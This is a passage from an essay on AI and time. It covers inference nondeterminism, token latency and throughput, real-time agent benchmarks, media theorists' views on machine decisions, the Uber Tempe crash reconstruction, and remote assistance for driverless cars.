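The Therac-25's software wasn't opaque either, since investigators could describe the faulty routines in a few dozen lines once they knew where to look. *Therac-25 software development and design*, a sidebar to Leveson and Turner's article, notes that tasks shared memory with no real synchronisation. A careful reader could have found this flaw without running the code. AECL's quality manager had told users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, but explained under questioning that he meant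 2,700 hours of use.

### Different answers to the same prompt

Language models are also difficult to replay because the same prompt can produce different answers even when the model is set not to choose at random. Models usually choose each token partly at random, but a user can set a value called the temperature to zero so that the model always takes the most probable token. The same prompt should then give the same answer every time. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked the model Qwen3-235B about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times.

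All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Each token affects the ones after it, so the answers could diverge further.

The cause was rounding. Computers store most of the numbers in a model with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, for example,

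(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds to 1,000 both times,

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference of this kind can decide which one the model writes.

Thinking Machines Lab found that repeating a prompt could give different outputs because of batching, in which a server processes several users' requests together. The size of the batch changes with the number of people using the service, and it affects how the software divides up long sums and therefore how the results are rounded. Other people's requests are thus part of the input, even when a user repeats the same prompt. Many engineers had instead blamed a race, in which the parallel parts of a chip finish their work in an unpredictable order, but the same large multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one chip, gave exactly the same result each time.

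The remedy was to rewrite the main calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the new version, or 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how developers built the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models.

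An exact replay needs the same equipment. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can change a model's answers. The effect is especially strong in models that reason at length before answering, because a small rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

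These results count against part of Berry's account. He writes that getting different answers to the same question is "not a bug" but the way the system works. That is true of the randomness that companies add on purpose. The remaining variation came from software that engineers had designed to keep their chips busy, and they could remove it by accepting slower service. But a repeatable answer is no easier to explain. Repeatability mainly helps researchers by letting them change one word of the prompt, as with the vodka and the champagne, and be sure that any difference in the answer comes from that word.

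### Which failures are due to speed

Speed is the only obstacle to understanding a process when people could learn what they want to know from a complete recording played slowly enough. This is true of the sorting program, and largely true of a stock-market crash that investigators reconstruct from trading records. Understanding the Therac-25 also required a recording, but one that preserved the timing of the key presses relative to the magnets. Watching the model more slowly would not have explained its varying answers about Feynman, because the missing information was the batch size. Even a perfect recording of all 23,820 multiplications in the digit network would not explain why it classified the picture as a zero. That requires a higher-level description, which researchers can so far provide only in part.

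Even when a slow replay explains everything, it comes too late for anyone the process has already harmed. But a safeguard can protect people from a fault that nobody understands. The Therac-20, an earlier machine, contained the same software error, but it had independent circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. The one at the University of Chicago blew fuses as often as three times a week whenever a new class of students began to practise on it, and for years nobody knew why. The physicist Frank Borger found the cause only after hearing about the accidents in Tyler.

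## How fast AI systems are

When a language model answers a question, the events involved last from trillionths of a second to several minutes, and training the model took months. Whether the system is faster than a person depends on which of these durations matters. GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, writes about ten times as fast as people read, yet it fails in most simple computer games that keep running while it chooses its next move.

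### One request, step by step

A transistor in a current chip switches in roughly ten trillionths of a second. Language models consist mostly of matrix multiplications, in which the chip multiplies a list of numbers by a large table of weights. How long this takes depends mainly on memory. Suppose the table has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, and each weight takes up two bytes. Nvidia's H100, a common graphics processor for AI, can fetch about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so loading the table takes

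4,096 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ÷ 3,350,000,000,000 bytes per second ≈ 10 microseconds.

A model performs hundreds of these multiplications for each token. Large models on ordinary chips need about 15 to 18 milliseconds per token, so roughly one new token appears with each refresh of a 60-hertz screen. A 300-word answer (400 tokens) takes about 7 seconds to write.

An AI agent also makes tool calls, such as running a program, searching the web or clicking on something. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) kept the median time between an agent's click and the resulting screenshot below 50 milliseconds, but agents often need more than ten seconds to choose a click. Some tool calls take hours, and a long task can contain thousands of calls. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* describes a 48-hour session in which models designed small proteins that attach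 to a target.

| Step | Typical duration | What a person can follow |
|---|---|---|
| A transistor switches | 10 trillionths of a second | Nothing |
| One matrix multiplication | 10 microseconds | Nothing |
| One token | 15 to 18 milliseconds; about 1 on specialised chips | Text growing, but not word by word |
| A short answer | 5 to 10 seconds, once it starts | The finished text |
| A tool call | 50 milliseconds to hours | Each call, if the agent makes few of them |
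| A long task | Hours to days | Progress reports and samples of the work |
| Training a leading model | Months | Test results and decisions about data |

### The wait for the first token

The time to first token is the delay between sending a request and seeing the answer begin. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1*, it ranges from 2.4 to 265 seconds for Astra and from 2.1 to 191 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. The difference comes mainly from the effort setting, which controls how much the model reasons before it answers. The output speed hardly changes, staying between 56 and 69 tokens a second. It counts only the time after the first piece of text arrives, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Opus 5* explains, so the user has to add the wait. For a 400-token answer from Astra, the total is

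lowest effort: 2.4 + 400 ÷ 56 ≈ 10 seconds,

highest effort: 265 + 400 ÷ 66 ≈ 271 seconds.

At the highest effort, the model generates output faster, but the user waits almost 30 times as long. In return, its score on Artificial Analysis' combined index of ten tests rises from 46 to 53. All these speeds apply only to the time of measurement. Another comparison by Artificial Analysis gives 52 tokens a second for Astra at the highest effort instead of 66, probably because server load varies.

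Long prompts add to the wait. Epoch AI, a research group, switched reasoning off and sent several models prompts of about 50,000 to 900,000 tokens. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, the time to first token in seconds was about

0.59 + 11.57x + 10.42x²,

where x is the length of the prompt in millions of tokens. That makes 1.2 seconds for 50,000 tokens and 18 seconds for 850,000. The squared term fits a design called full attention, in which the model relates each token to every earlier one, so doubling the prompt quadruples that part of the work. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 needed about 0.13 seconds for every additional 10,000 tokens, however long the prompt already was. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's models rely much less on full attention.

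### Why specialised chips write faster

To write one token, a chip has to go through practically all the weights the model uses, and for the next token it has to go through them again. A model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each fills 16 billion bytes, which an H100 needs about 5 milliseconds to load. The calculation takes far less time. The chip can perform up to about 1,000 trillion operations a second, so the 16 billion operations for one token take

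16 billion ÷ 1,000 trillion per second = 16 microseconds.

With only one user, the arithmetic units would therefore spend more than 99 per cent of their time waiting for data.

Cerebras makes very large chips with memory right beside the arithmetic units, which reduces the time spent loading data. VentureBeat (2026) reported in May that Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights, at 981 tokens a second. This was 6.7 times the speed of the next provider, which used graphics processors (about 146 tokens a second), and 23 times the median (about 43). In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a service on Cerebras chips that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens a second, up to 14 times the standard speed.

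Faster writing also shortens the time a model spends reasoning before it answers. If Astra spends its 265 seconds writing at 66 tokens a second, it produces about 17,500 tokens of reasoning. At 750 tokens a second, the same reasoning would take about 23 seconds. A programmer waiting for an answer would benefit greatly, but 23 seconds is still far too long for a task like catching a falling cup.

### More text than anyone can read

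At 100 tokens a second, a model that writes without stopping for an hour produces

100 tokens per second × 3,600 seconds × 0.75 words per token = 270,000 words.

Adults typically read English at about 240 words a minute, so reading all this takes

270,000 words ÷ 240 words per minute = 1,125 minutes,

or almost 19 hours. Nineteen people reading without a break could just about keep up with one model. At 981 tokens a second, an hour of output would take 184 hours to read. Much of what a model writes is rough reasoning that nobody needs to read in full, so these figures are upper limits on the work of checking it. They still show that people can't supervise a model by reading along.

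This example is about throughput, and the model would write just as many words in the hour whether its first token came after two seconds or ten. A company can also run many copies at once. Anthropic said in September 2026 that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling the gene-editing tool CRISPR, as CNN (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Together the agents worked for

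950 agents × 21 hours = 19,950 agent-hours.

A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need ten years to work 20,000 hours, the equivalent of 20,000 agent-hours in time alone. But an agent may spend part of an hour waiting for a database or repeating another agent's search, so agent-hours don't measure how much human work was replaced.

Running copies in parallel increases the volume of work without making any copy faster. It suits a search, because 950 agents can look in 950 places at once, but it helps much less with a calculation in which each step needs the previous result. Anthropic provided up to 12,500 hours of chip time for the protein-design session, enough to keep about 260 chips busy throughout, but the session still took 48 hours.

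Sharing a chip among more requests can raise its total output but make each answer slower. Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026), in *Late but Valuable*, ran a model with 8 billion weights on one graphics processor and raised the number of simultaneous requests from 8 to 56. Total output in tokens per second tripled, because once the chip has loaded some weights, it can use them for every request in the batch. But each answer came out at roughly half the speed, and some had to wait longer to start. The share of answers that met a 45-second deadline fell from 79.2 to 1.4 per cent.

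### When the task does not wait

A slow model may fail at a video game because it runs out of time or because it can't play the game at any speed. To distinguish the two, Aggarwal and Welleck built 100 small games whose clocks they could slow down or stop. In one, the player enters a code on a keyboard whose keys keep moving through space. At the highest difficulty, most of Astra's failures at normal speed were due to lack of time. It passed 9 per cent of the games at normal speed, 17 per cent when they ran 4 times slower, 48 per cent at 16 times slower, 57 per cent at 64 times slower, and 75 per cent when the game stopped until Astra moved.

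Raising Astra's reasoning effort from low to very high increased its pass rate from 58 to 75 per cent when the game was paused while it reasoned, but only from 8 to 9 per cent at normal speed. One of the researchers, who hadn't seen the games before, solved 9 of 20 (45 per cent) in an average of 2.2 minutes, while Astra took 7.2 minutes per attempt. One player is weak evidence about people in general, but the gap between 45 and 9 per cent is large.

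Slow answers can come from slow servers or from too much reasoning. *Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separated these causes with a "token clock", which counts every 64 tokens as one second regardless of hardware speed. On its 50 games and web tasks, Claude Opus 5 at high effort succeeded in 70 per cent when the task waited for its answer, 14 per cent in actual time and 30 per cent on the token clock. At low effort it reached 44 per cent on the token clock, so excessive reasoning caused part of the problem. In the board game Gomoku, Gemini 3.8 Flash noted the ten-second limit for a move but kept rechecking coordinates and took 12.5 seconds.

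However, speed alone isn't enough to complete the tasks. A model called Jev 1.13 responded in under a second but completed only 8 per cent of them in all three attempts. An AI judge attributed only 41 per cent of the 12 models' failures to timing. The rest included incomplete attempts, misread screens and misplaced clicks.

People did better than the models at the games, with 72 per cent against 31.7 for the best agent. On the web tasks, such as winning an auction without exceeding a price limit, Astra succeeded in 52.2 per cent and people in 7.3. Tang and colleagues think people needed more time to understand the unfamiliar rules. The models also received a list of the buttons and fields they could use, which may have helped them. Even so, the results suggest that whether people or language models are faster depends on the task. People react faster to a moving obstacle, but a model can read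 a page of instructions in less time than a person takes to read the first paragraph.

Driving is more like the games. A car at 50 kilometres an hour would travel about 29 metres during Fable's shortest wait for a first token. Neural networks in self-driving cars usually have to respond within tens of milliseconds, according to a chapter in the volume by Volmar and Stine. Networks can do this if they are small enough and give their result without first writing out their reasoning.

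### Combining fast and slow models

One remedy is to let a fast model act while a slow one plans. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) tested this in three games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. Each game advanced after a fixed number of tokens, and if the agent hadn't chosen a move by then, it used a default one, such as going straight on.

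A "reactive" agent gave a short answer at every step. It always kept up, but as the games became harder its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15, where 1 was the best result any agent achieved. For example, it would steer the snake to the nearest food and into a trap. A "planning" agent reasoned at length and scored 0.92 when it had 32,000 tokens per step, but only 0.05 when it had 4,000, because the snake had moved before the plan was ready. The combined agent ran a fast model and a slow model at once, and the fast one could use the slow one's unfinished reasoning. Under the same increase in time pressure, its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58.

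Wen and colleagues also ran the games by an ordinary clock. Their models needed 0.047 seconds per token, so a step of 8,000 tokens lasted

8,000 tokens × 0.047 seconds per token = 376 seconds,

or about six minutes. These were the scores at that pace:

| Game | Reactive | Planning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

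The combination clearly helped, but the snake moved only once every six minutes, so the game barely tested reaction speed. At 981 tokens a second, a step would still take eight seconds. *The World Won't Wait* (2026) applies the same division of labour to games in which Mario keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump.

A model can also write a program that acts for it. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra do this, its pass rate at normal speed rose from 9 to 31 per cent. For the moving keyboard, Astra wrote a script that found each key by comparing images and clicked it within 200 milliseconds, about as quickly as a person reacts to a light. Astra did its slow reasoning before the script had to act, as engineers do when they design a household safety switch. But this works only if the model can specify in advance what the program should look for. In the study by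 Wen and colleagues, programs written by the planning model helped with crossing the road but did worse than direct planning in the other two games.

### What a late answer is worth

Deadlines can also distort tests of how useful reasoning is. Barazandeh and colleagues gave models simulated laboratory decisions, such as whether to accept a sample of optical fibre. If no answer arrived in time, the system rejected the sample. Multiplying the share of answers that arrive in time by the average value of an answer gives a wrong estimate of usefulness if the model takes longest over the cases where its answer helps most.

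Suppose half the answers arrive in time, and the average answer is worth 0.2 more than rejecting the sample. The evaluator expects a gain of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. But if the punctual answers are worth 0.05 and the late ones 0.35, the laboratory gets only 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. When every answer is valid, the overestimate is

t × (1 − t) × (value of late answers − value of punctual answers),

where t is the share that arrives in time. Here it comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.075.

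With Claude Haiku 5.5 and a deadline of 2.1 seconds, late answers were worth about five times as much as punctual ones. The simple multiplication predicted that reasoning would do about as well as answering directly, but reasoning delivered less than half as much. A repeat with 300 new decisions confirmed the overestimate but not which mode was better. The decisions were artificial, so Barazandeh and colleagues don't claim to know the losses in a real laboratory. Their warning applies wherever hard cases take longer, as they probably do in most settings.

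### Sudmann on massive parallelism

The media scholar Andreas Sudmann thinks that neural networks differ from earlier computers in their relation to time. In his chapter in Volmar and Stine's volume, he disagrees with Kittler, who wrote in the late 1980s that AI systems ran faster and more in parallel than older machines but not in a fundamentally different way. A conventional computer, Sudmann argues, works through its instructions one after another, while the units of a network respond to an input together. He calls this "massive parallelism" the essential characteristic of neural networks. He also considers the finely graded strengths of their connections almost analogue, and so places the networks in a "post-digital" culture.

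The small network that recognises handwritten digits shows how far this is true. None of the 30 units in its middle layer needs another's result, so a graphics processor can calculate them all at once. But the ten output units have to wait for the middle layer. A large language model might have 80 such layers. To write 1,000 tokens, it has to go through

80 layers × 1,000 tokens = 80,000 steps

in order, because each new token depends on the ones before it. More processors can speed up a step, but they can't do the last step first. Engineers can save some time by letting a small model guess several tokens, which the large one then checks together, but it has to discard the wrong guesses.

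Epoch AI found that GPT-5.6 Sol took about 18 seconds to process a prompt of 850,000 tokens, or some 47,000 tokens a second. At its standard speed, it writes about 54 tokens a second, nearly 900 times fewer. Input is faster because a model can process the tokens of a prompt in parallel. Sudmann's description therefore fits the input well but the output badly. It also fits the input better than it did for the recurrent networks he discusses, which process a sequence one element at a time.

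It doesn't follow that neural networks break with digital computers, and Kittler's view is more convincing on this point. Graphics processors, originally built to calculate many points of a picture at once, run stored programs on a clock. An ordinary processor can run the same network more slowly and get the same result, apart from rounding. Sudmann himself says that it doesn't matter whether a network exists as software or hardware, and concedes in a note that such systems are deterministic. If so, parallelism is a property of the calculation that good hardware can exploit, not a new kind of time. The graded weights are also ordinary digital numbers with limited precision, which is why rounding could change a model's answers about Feynman.

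### Labelling and training on human time

Sudmann is more convincing about the work required before a network can respond at all. He did ethnographic research at TwentyBN, a company in Toronto and Berlin that trained networks to recognise movements in video. Its fitness app had to alert users immediately when they did a push-up incorrectly. First, the company needed hundreds of thousands of short clips of people opening, throwing or stacking things, labelled by action.

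Companies hire online workers to produce and label such data, since hundreds of people can work on it at once. The pay is low, so the workers have to hurry, and some cheat to get through more tasks. TwentyBN therefore had to check the results with test programs or by hand. Sudmann writes that creating suitable data can take months or even years, and training a network can take from a few hours to several weeks. He also writes that learning algorithms have a time of their own, at least partly independent of commercial schedules. This is true in that a network may need millions of training cycles regardless of the company's deadlines, though the company can buy more chips to finish them sooner.

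A trained network also depends on the world staying much the same. That is reasonable to assume for push-ups but not for computer security, where attackers change their methods as soon as the old ones stop working. Learning continuously from users has its own risks. In 2016, Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because users had trained it to make racist and sexist remarks. A finished model's response time does not include this labour and maintenance.

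### The 2026 conference on AI and time

Media theorists have since extended the question beyond processing speed. A conference in Rome and online in April 2026, announced in Bibliotheca Hertziana's *Temporalities of AI* (2026), was about how machines encode time and how they structure people's experience of it. Its organisers, Leonardo Impett, Eryk Salvaggio and Alessandro Trevisan, wanted to connect levels that researchers usually treat separately, from the architecture of networks to the working hours of the people who label data. Dasha Simons, Sal Hagen and Louis Ravn spoke on the rhythms of deep learning, and Francesco Agnellini on backpropagation (the method that adjusts a network's weights by working backwards from its errors). Catherine Wieczorek and Annabel Rothschild discussed "temporal mismatch" in AI infrastructure, while Emanuele Andreoli and Mitra Azar returned to the "missing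 half-second" and proposed a "right to intermittence".

The broad scope is sensible because the relevant durations range from microseconds to years. However, "temporality" could end up covering everything. A data labeller's wages and the order of a network's layers both involve time, but a theory of one may explain nothing about the other.

Yannick Fritz of the University of Basel proposed a more specific concept, "entextualization time". *Entextualization Time. Its Models and Medialities Between Human and Machine* (University of Basel, 2026) describes it as the time "semiotic processes of any kind" take to enter new contexts of human or machine knowledge. These processes involve signs, such as speech, writing and pictures. Fritz argues that this interval is becoming central to competition between AI companies, alongside the time it takes to train a model or answer a prompt.

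If a town council publishes a new parking rule at noon, a chatbot with web search might use it in an answer five minutes later, while a chatbot without search would have to wait for a new model, perhaps for months. Both might write 60 tokens a second. The time a text takes to enter a new context captures this difference, which speed figures miss, and explains why companies pay for fresh data as well as fast chips. To measure it, a researcher would have to decide whether a text enters a new context when a company copies it, when a model trains on it, or when somebody reads an answer that depends on it. These moments could be months apart for the parking rule.

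## Decisions made before a driver can react

In late 2016, a Tesla on a Dutch motorway sounded a warning and began to brake before its driver could see anything wrong. Moments later, the car in front ran into the one ahead of it. Nobody was hurt, and the driver posted a video of the crash online. The media theorist Florian Sprenger opens his chapter in Volmar and Stine's volume with this video. Two months before the crash, a software update had changed how the Tesla used its radar. Some of the signal bounces off the road under the car in front, so the computer could now track a second car hidden from the driver. It calculated from the vehicles' speeds and directions that a collision was likely.

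Sprenger calls the choice to brake a micro-decision, an automated choice between alternatives. Computers make such choices in great numbers and too fast for human attention. He also introduces the "interval of intervention", the time between registering an event and reacting to it. It makes sense to end this interval at the last moment when braking or steering would help, because a later reaction can't change the outcome. In the Dutch case, he writes, the car's interval and the driver's didn't overlap. The car's was nearly over before the driver had anything to react to.

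Speed was only part of the reason. A driver with instant reactions would have done no better, because there was nothing to see. A lorry driver sitting high enough to see over the car in front, however, might have braked in time at ordinary human speed. Sprenger admits that the Tesla's driver could perhaps have reacted to a visible collision, though he thinks it would probably have taken too long. The radar mainly gave the car an earlier start, which would have helped even with a slower computer.

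He also insists that the car never reacts in "real time", by which he means instantly, because every micro-decision takes time to carry out. In the engineers' sense, the Tesla did act in real time, because it braked before its deadline.

### Hick's law

A driver who notices a hazard has to choose between braking, steering and carrying on, which takes longer than a simple reaction to a light. The psychologist William Edmund Hick measured the cost of such choices in 1952. His subjects faced up to ten lamps and had a key for each, and when a lamp flashed, they pressed the matching key. Reaction time rose with the number of lamps, but more and more slowly. For *n* equally likely lamps, Hick's law gives the time as

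T = b × log₂(n + 1),

where b is a constant that depends on the person and the task. The extra 1 is usually explained as the possibility that no lamp flashes, since the subject also has to decide whether anything has happened. If b is 150 milliseconds, then

1 lamp: 150 × log₂ 2 = 150 milliseconds,

3 lamps: 150 × log₂ 4 = 300 milliseconds,

7 lamps: 150 × log₂ 8 = 450 milliseconds.

The logarithm comes from information theory. Picking one of eight possibilities takes three yes-or-no questions, or three bits, and picking one of sixteen takes four. Hick's result suggests that people need a roughly constant time for each bit.

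As Sprenger points out, Hick's law applies only to simple, quick choices. Hick's subjects also knew that a lamp was about to flash and had their fingers ready, whereas a driver may not be expecting anything and has to move a foot to the brake. Designers of road junctions and dashboards have still used the law, and a BMW project used a model of human reaction time to work out when an emergency brake should act.

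Sprenger concludes that reaction time is decision time in both people and machines, and that a self-driving car therefore has an automated form of reaction time. The comparison is weak for the machine because, by his own account, the Tesla's processor is so fast that its calculation time is "almost negligible". He puts its speed at 8 trillion operations a second, which he calls a clock rate although it measures throughput. That speed allows 400 billion operations between radar pulses, so doubling the number of options might add only microseconds. Most of the car's delay comes from its sensors and brakes, which Hick's law doesn't describe.

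### What a faster reaction gains

The radar in Sprenger's example sends a signal every 50 milliseconds, and the brakes need 150 milliseconds to reach full force, which makes 200 milliseconds together. Drivers are often assumed to need about 1.5 seconds to notice a hazard and press the brake. At 130 kilometres an hour, a car covers 36.1 metres a second, so before it brakes fully it travels

driver: 36.1 metres per second × 1.5 seconds ≈ 54 metres,

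car: 36.1 metres per second × 0.2 seconds ≈ 7 metres.

These figures measure different things. The driver's 1.5 seconds include recognising the hazard and choosing what to do, while the car's 200 milliseconds cover only the wait for the next radar pulse and the build-up of braking force. They leave out the time to identify an object, predict its path, rule out a false alarm and pass commands between the car's computers. If the program waits for five more radar pulses to confirm a detection, it adds 250 milliseconds, or another 9 metres. Braking force also takes time to build up when the driver brakes, which adds about 5 metres to the driver's distance.

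Both figures also leave out the braking itself. On a dry road, a car that slows by 8 metres per second every second needs

36.1² ÷ (2 × 8) ≈ 81 metres

to stop from this speed. The total is therefore about 135 metres with the driver and 88 with the car. The quicker reaction shortens the stopping distance by about a third, which can easily decide whether there is a crash, but it is much less than the comparison of 54 and 7 metres suggests.

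### Does the car decide anything?

Suppose a program estimates the likelihood of a collision 20 times a second, and brakes when the estimate goes above 20 per cent. Sprenger thinks that describing this as only following a rule misses something, and prefers to speak of decisions for three reasons.

A self-driving car's program chooses between possible futures, such as one in which the car keeps its speed and crashes and another in which it brakes and doesn't. It can't observe either future directly. Sprenger's article *Microdecisions and autonomy in self-driving cars* describes the car's model of its surroundings as made up of "nothing other than probabilities" about states and events. The choice also takes time, during which the outcome is still open. Sprenger treats the choice as one that could have gone otherwise, following the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, for whom a decision needs real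 alternatives beforehand and, once made, is fixed but might still have been different.

He also separates micro-decisions from algorithms, because a micro-decision works only if it is fast enough, and an algorithm is the same at any speed. A person could do the Tesla's calculations by hand and get the same answer, but it would come years after the crash. This distinction is his most useful point, and it holds whether or not "decision" is the right word.

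A deterministic program brakes every time it gets the same sensor readings in the same state, so an obvious objection is that it decides nothing. Sprenger replies that if micro-decisions were determined, nobody could change them, they would be tied to the past, they couldn't cope with unpredictable traffic, and they would take no time. None of this follows. Programmers can replace a deterministic program, and such a program can calculate next year's eclipses. A thermostat copes with weather that nobody predicted. A row of dominoes takes time to fall, although each one makes the next fall.

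The car does decide in a weaker sense. It compares several options, as a chess program does when picking a move, and would have picked another if the readings had been different. "Decision" is therefore a reasonable word, but the program isn't free to brake or not in the same situation. Given identical readings, it could have acted differently only if someone had written, trained or set it up differently.

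This matters for responsibility, Sprenger's main concern. He fears that if people treat a machine's choices as something that "necessarily happens as it happens", they will stop arguing about them. The argument should be about the 20 per cent figure, which people chose. Sprenger acknowledges that the car's micro-decisions rest on what he calls macro-decisions, which manufacturers, regulators and engineers make beforehand, for instance that pedestrians' safety counts for more than passengers'. Machine learning complicates this, because training may produce a boundary between braking and driving on that no engineer chose or could state. But people still select the data and the tests, and decide when the car is good enough for public roads.

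The time available affects the question raised by the philosopher Philippa Foot's trolley problem. In her 1967 version, the driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where five people are working or steer onto one where one person is. Writers on self-driving cars often use the example to ask whom a car should hit. Sprenger remarks that Foot never says how long the driver has, although a real driver would have only a few seconds and couldn't think the matter through, while a car can finish its calculation in that time.

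His remark bears more on blame than on the right answer. If it is better to kill one person than five, that is true whether the driver has two seconds or an hour, but people would judge a panicking driver less harshly than one with time to think. The engineers of a self-driving car can't use this excuse, because they may have had years. The example is also unrealistic because Foot's driver already knows that there are people on the tracks and what will happen to them, while a car may spend most of its interval of intervention trying to identify what is in front of it.

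### The Uber crash in Tempe

That is what happened on the evening of 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at a place without a crosswalk. The car was driving itself at about 70 kilometres an hour, with an employee behind the wheel who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) runs as follows:

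| Seconds before impact | The system's label for Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Detected her by radar, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Treated her as standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Expected her to move along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Switched between these two predictions |
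| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Expected her to move along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Registered an emergency and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Bicycle | The employee took the wheel |

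The system first detected her when the car was about 110 metres away, which left plenty of time to react. But each time it changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier positions, and it couldn't work out from a single position that she was crossing the road. It never labelled her a pedestrian either, because its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Sprenger writes of micro-decisions that "their quantity is their quality". Here the frequent relabelling made the prediction worse, and a program that had kept the label "unknown object" along with a record of her movements might have done better.

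Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay, which they called "action suppression", because they worried about false alarms. The worry was reasonable, since needless hard braking would make rear-end collisions more likely, and in 25 of the 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars since September 2016, another vehicle had hit the test car from behind. During the delay, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the employee was supposed to step in. But the system gave no warning when the delay began, so a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react could step in within that second only if they had already noticed the danger. The alarm came 0.2 seconds before impact, about the time a person needs to press a button when a light comes on.

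After the delay, the system could brake by at most 7 metres per second every second. If this was too little to prevent a collision, it didn't brake hard at all, even to make the impact less severe. The car hit Herzberg at 63 kilometres an hour. A rough calculation shows what the rule cost. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was moving at 19.3 metres a second and was about 22 metres away. If it had braked at its limit from that moment, its speed on reaching her would have been

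√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22) ≈ 8 metres per second,

or 29 kilometres an hour. This ignores the time the brakes take to build up, but the impact would still have been far slower.

Uber built its test car on a Volvo that had its own emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize commands from both. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's walk, assuming perfect sensors. The factory system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and, if the driver did nothing, braked by itself 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the variations, this automatic braking alone slowed the car enough for her to get out of the way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 kilometres an hour. Uber's system registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before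 impact, then spent another second without braking.

The employee had more time to react than any of these intervals. At 72 kilometres an hour, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres, and braking at Uber's limit takes another 29, so a driver who noticed Herzberg three seconds before impact could have stopped. The NTSB agrees that an attentive employee would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. But she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before impact, looked up one second before impact, and braked 0.7 seconds after impact. She had been looking down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads that evening.

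The NTSB named the Uber employee's distraction as the probable cause and listed the company's weak safety culture among the contributing factors. It called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", which means trusting a machine because it usually works. The employee had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the staff in each car from two to one less than five months earlier. Sprenger cites Mica Endsley, who studied a Tesla Model S and similarly argued that comfortable automation can make drivers less attentive and so slower to react. It seems fair to blame the employee for watching television, but a company that relies on someone to spend hours watching a machine that rarely fails should expect attention to slip.

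After the crash, Uber changed the system to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limit allows even if it can only soften a collision. These changes did not require a faster computer, but Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

### Remote staff for driverless cars

Driverless taxis have people who help them from a distance. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies what these people do. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can offer information and advice but can't steer, brake or accelerate. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck carries out a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the motorway.

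Waymo, the largest of the taxi services, works in a similar way. When a car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked lane, it sends a question to a pool of staff. Whoever is free looks at the scene and answers or suggests a path. The car keeps driving in the meantime, and can delay or reject the suggestion. One car waited because it had detected a cyclist about to enter the suggested path. In its letter to Markey, Waymo says that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average, that the car usually resolves its question before the answer arrives, and that the requests aren't meant for avoiding collisions.

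The numbers make it clear why they couldn't be. Waymo gives the typical one-way delay between car and staff as 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad, which are in the Philippines. If a remote worker saw a child run into the road and could press a brake, the picture would need one trip and the command another. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the total would be

American centre: 0.15 + 1.5 + 0.15 = 1.8 seconds,

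overseas centre: 0.25 + 1.5 + 0.25 = 2.0 seconds.

At 50 kilometres an hour, the car would travel 25 metres in the first case and 28 in the second before it began to brake. The worker would also have to be watching already. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote staff on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per person.

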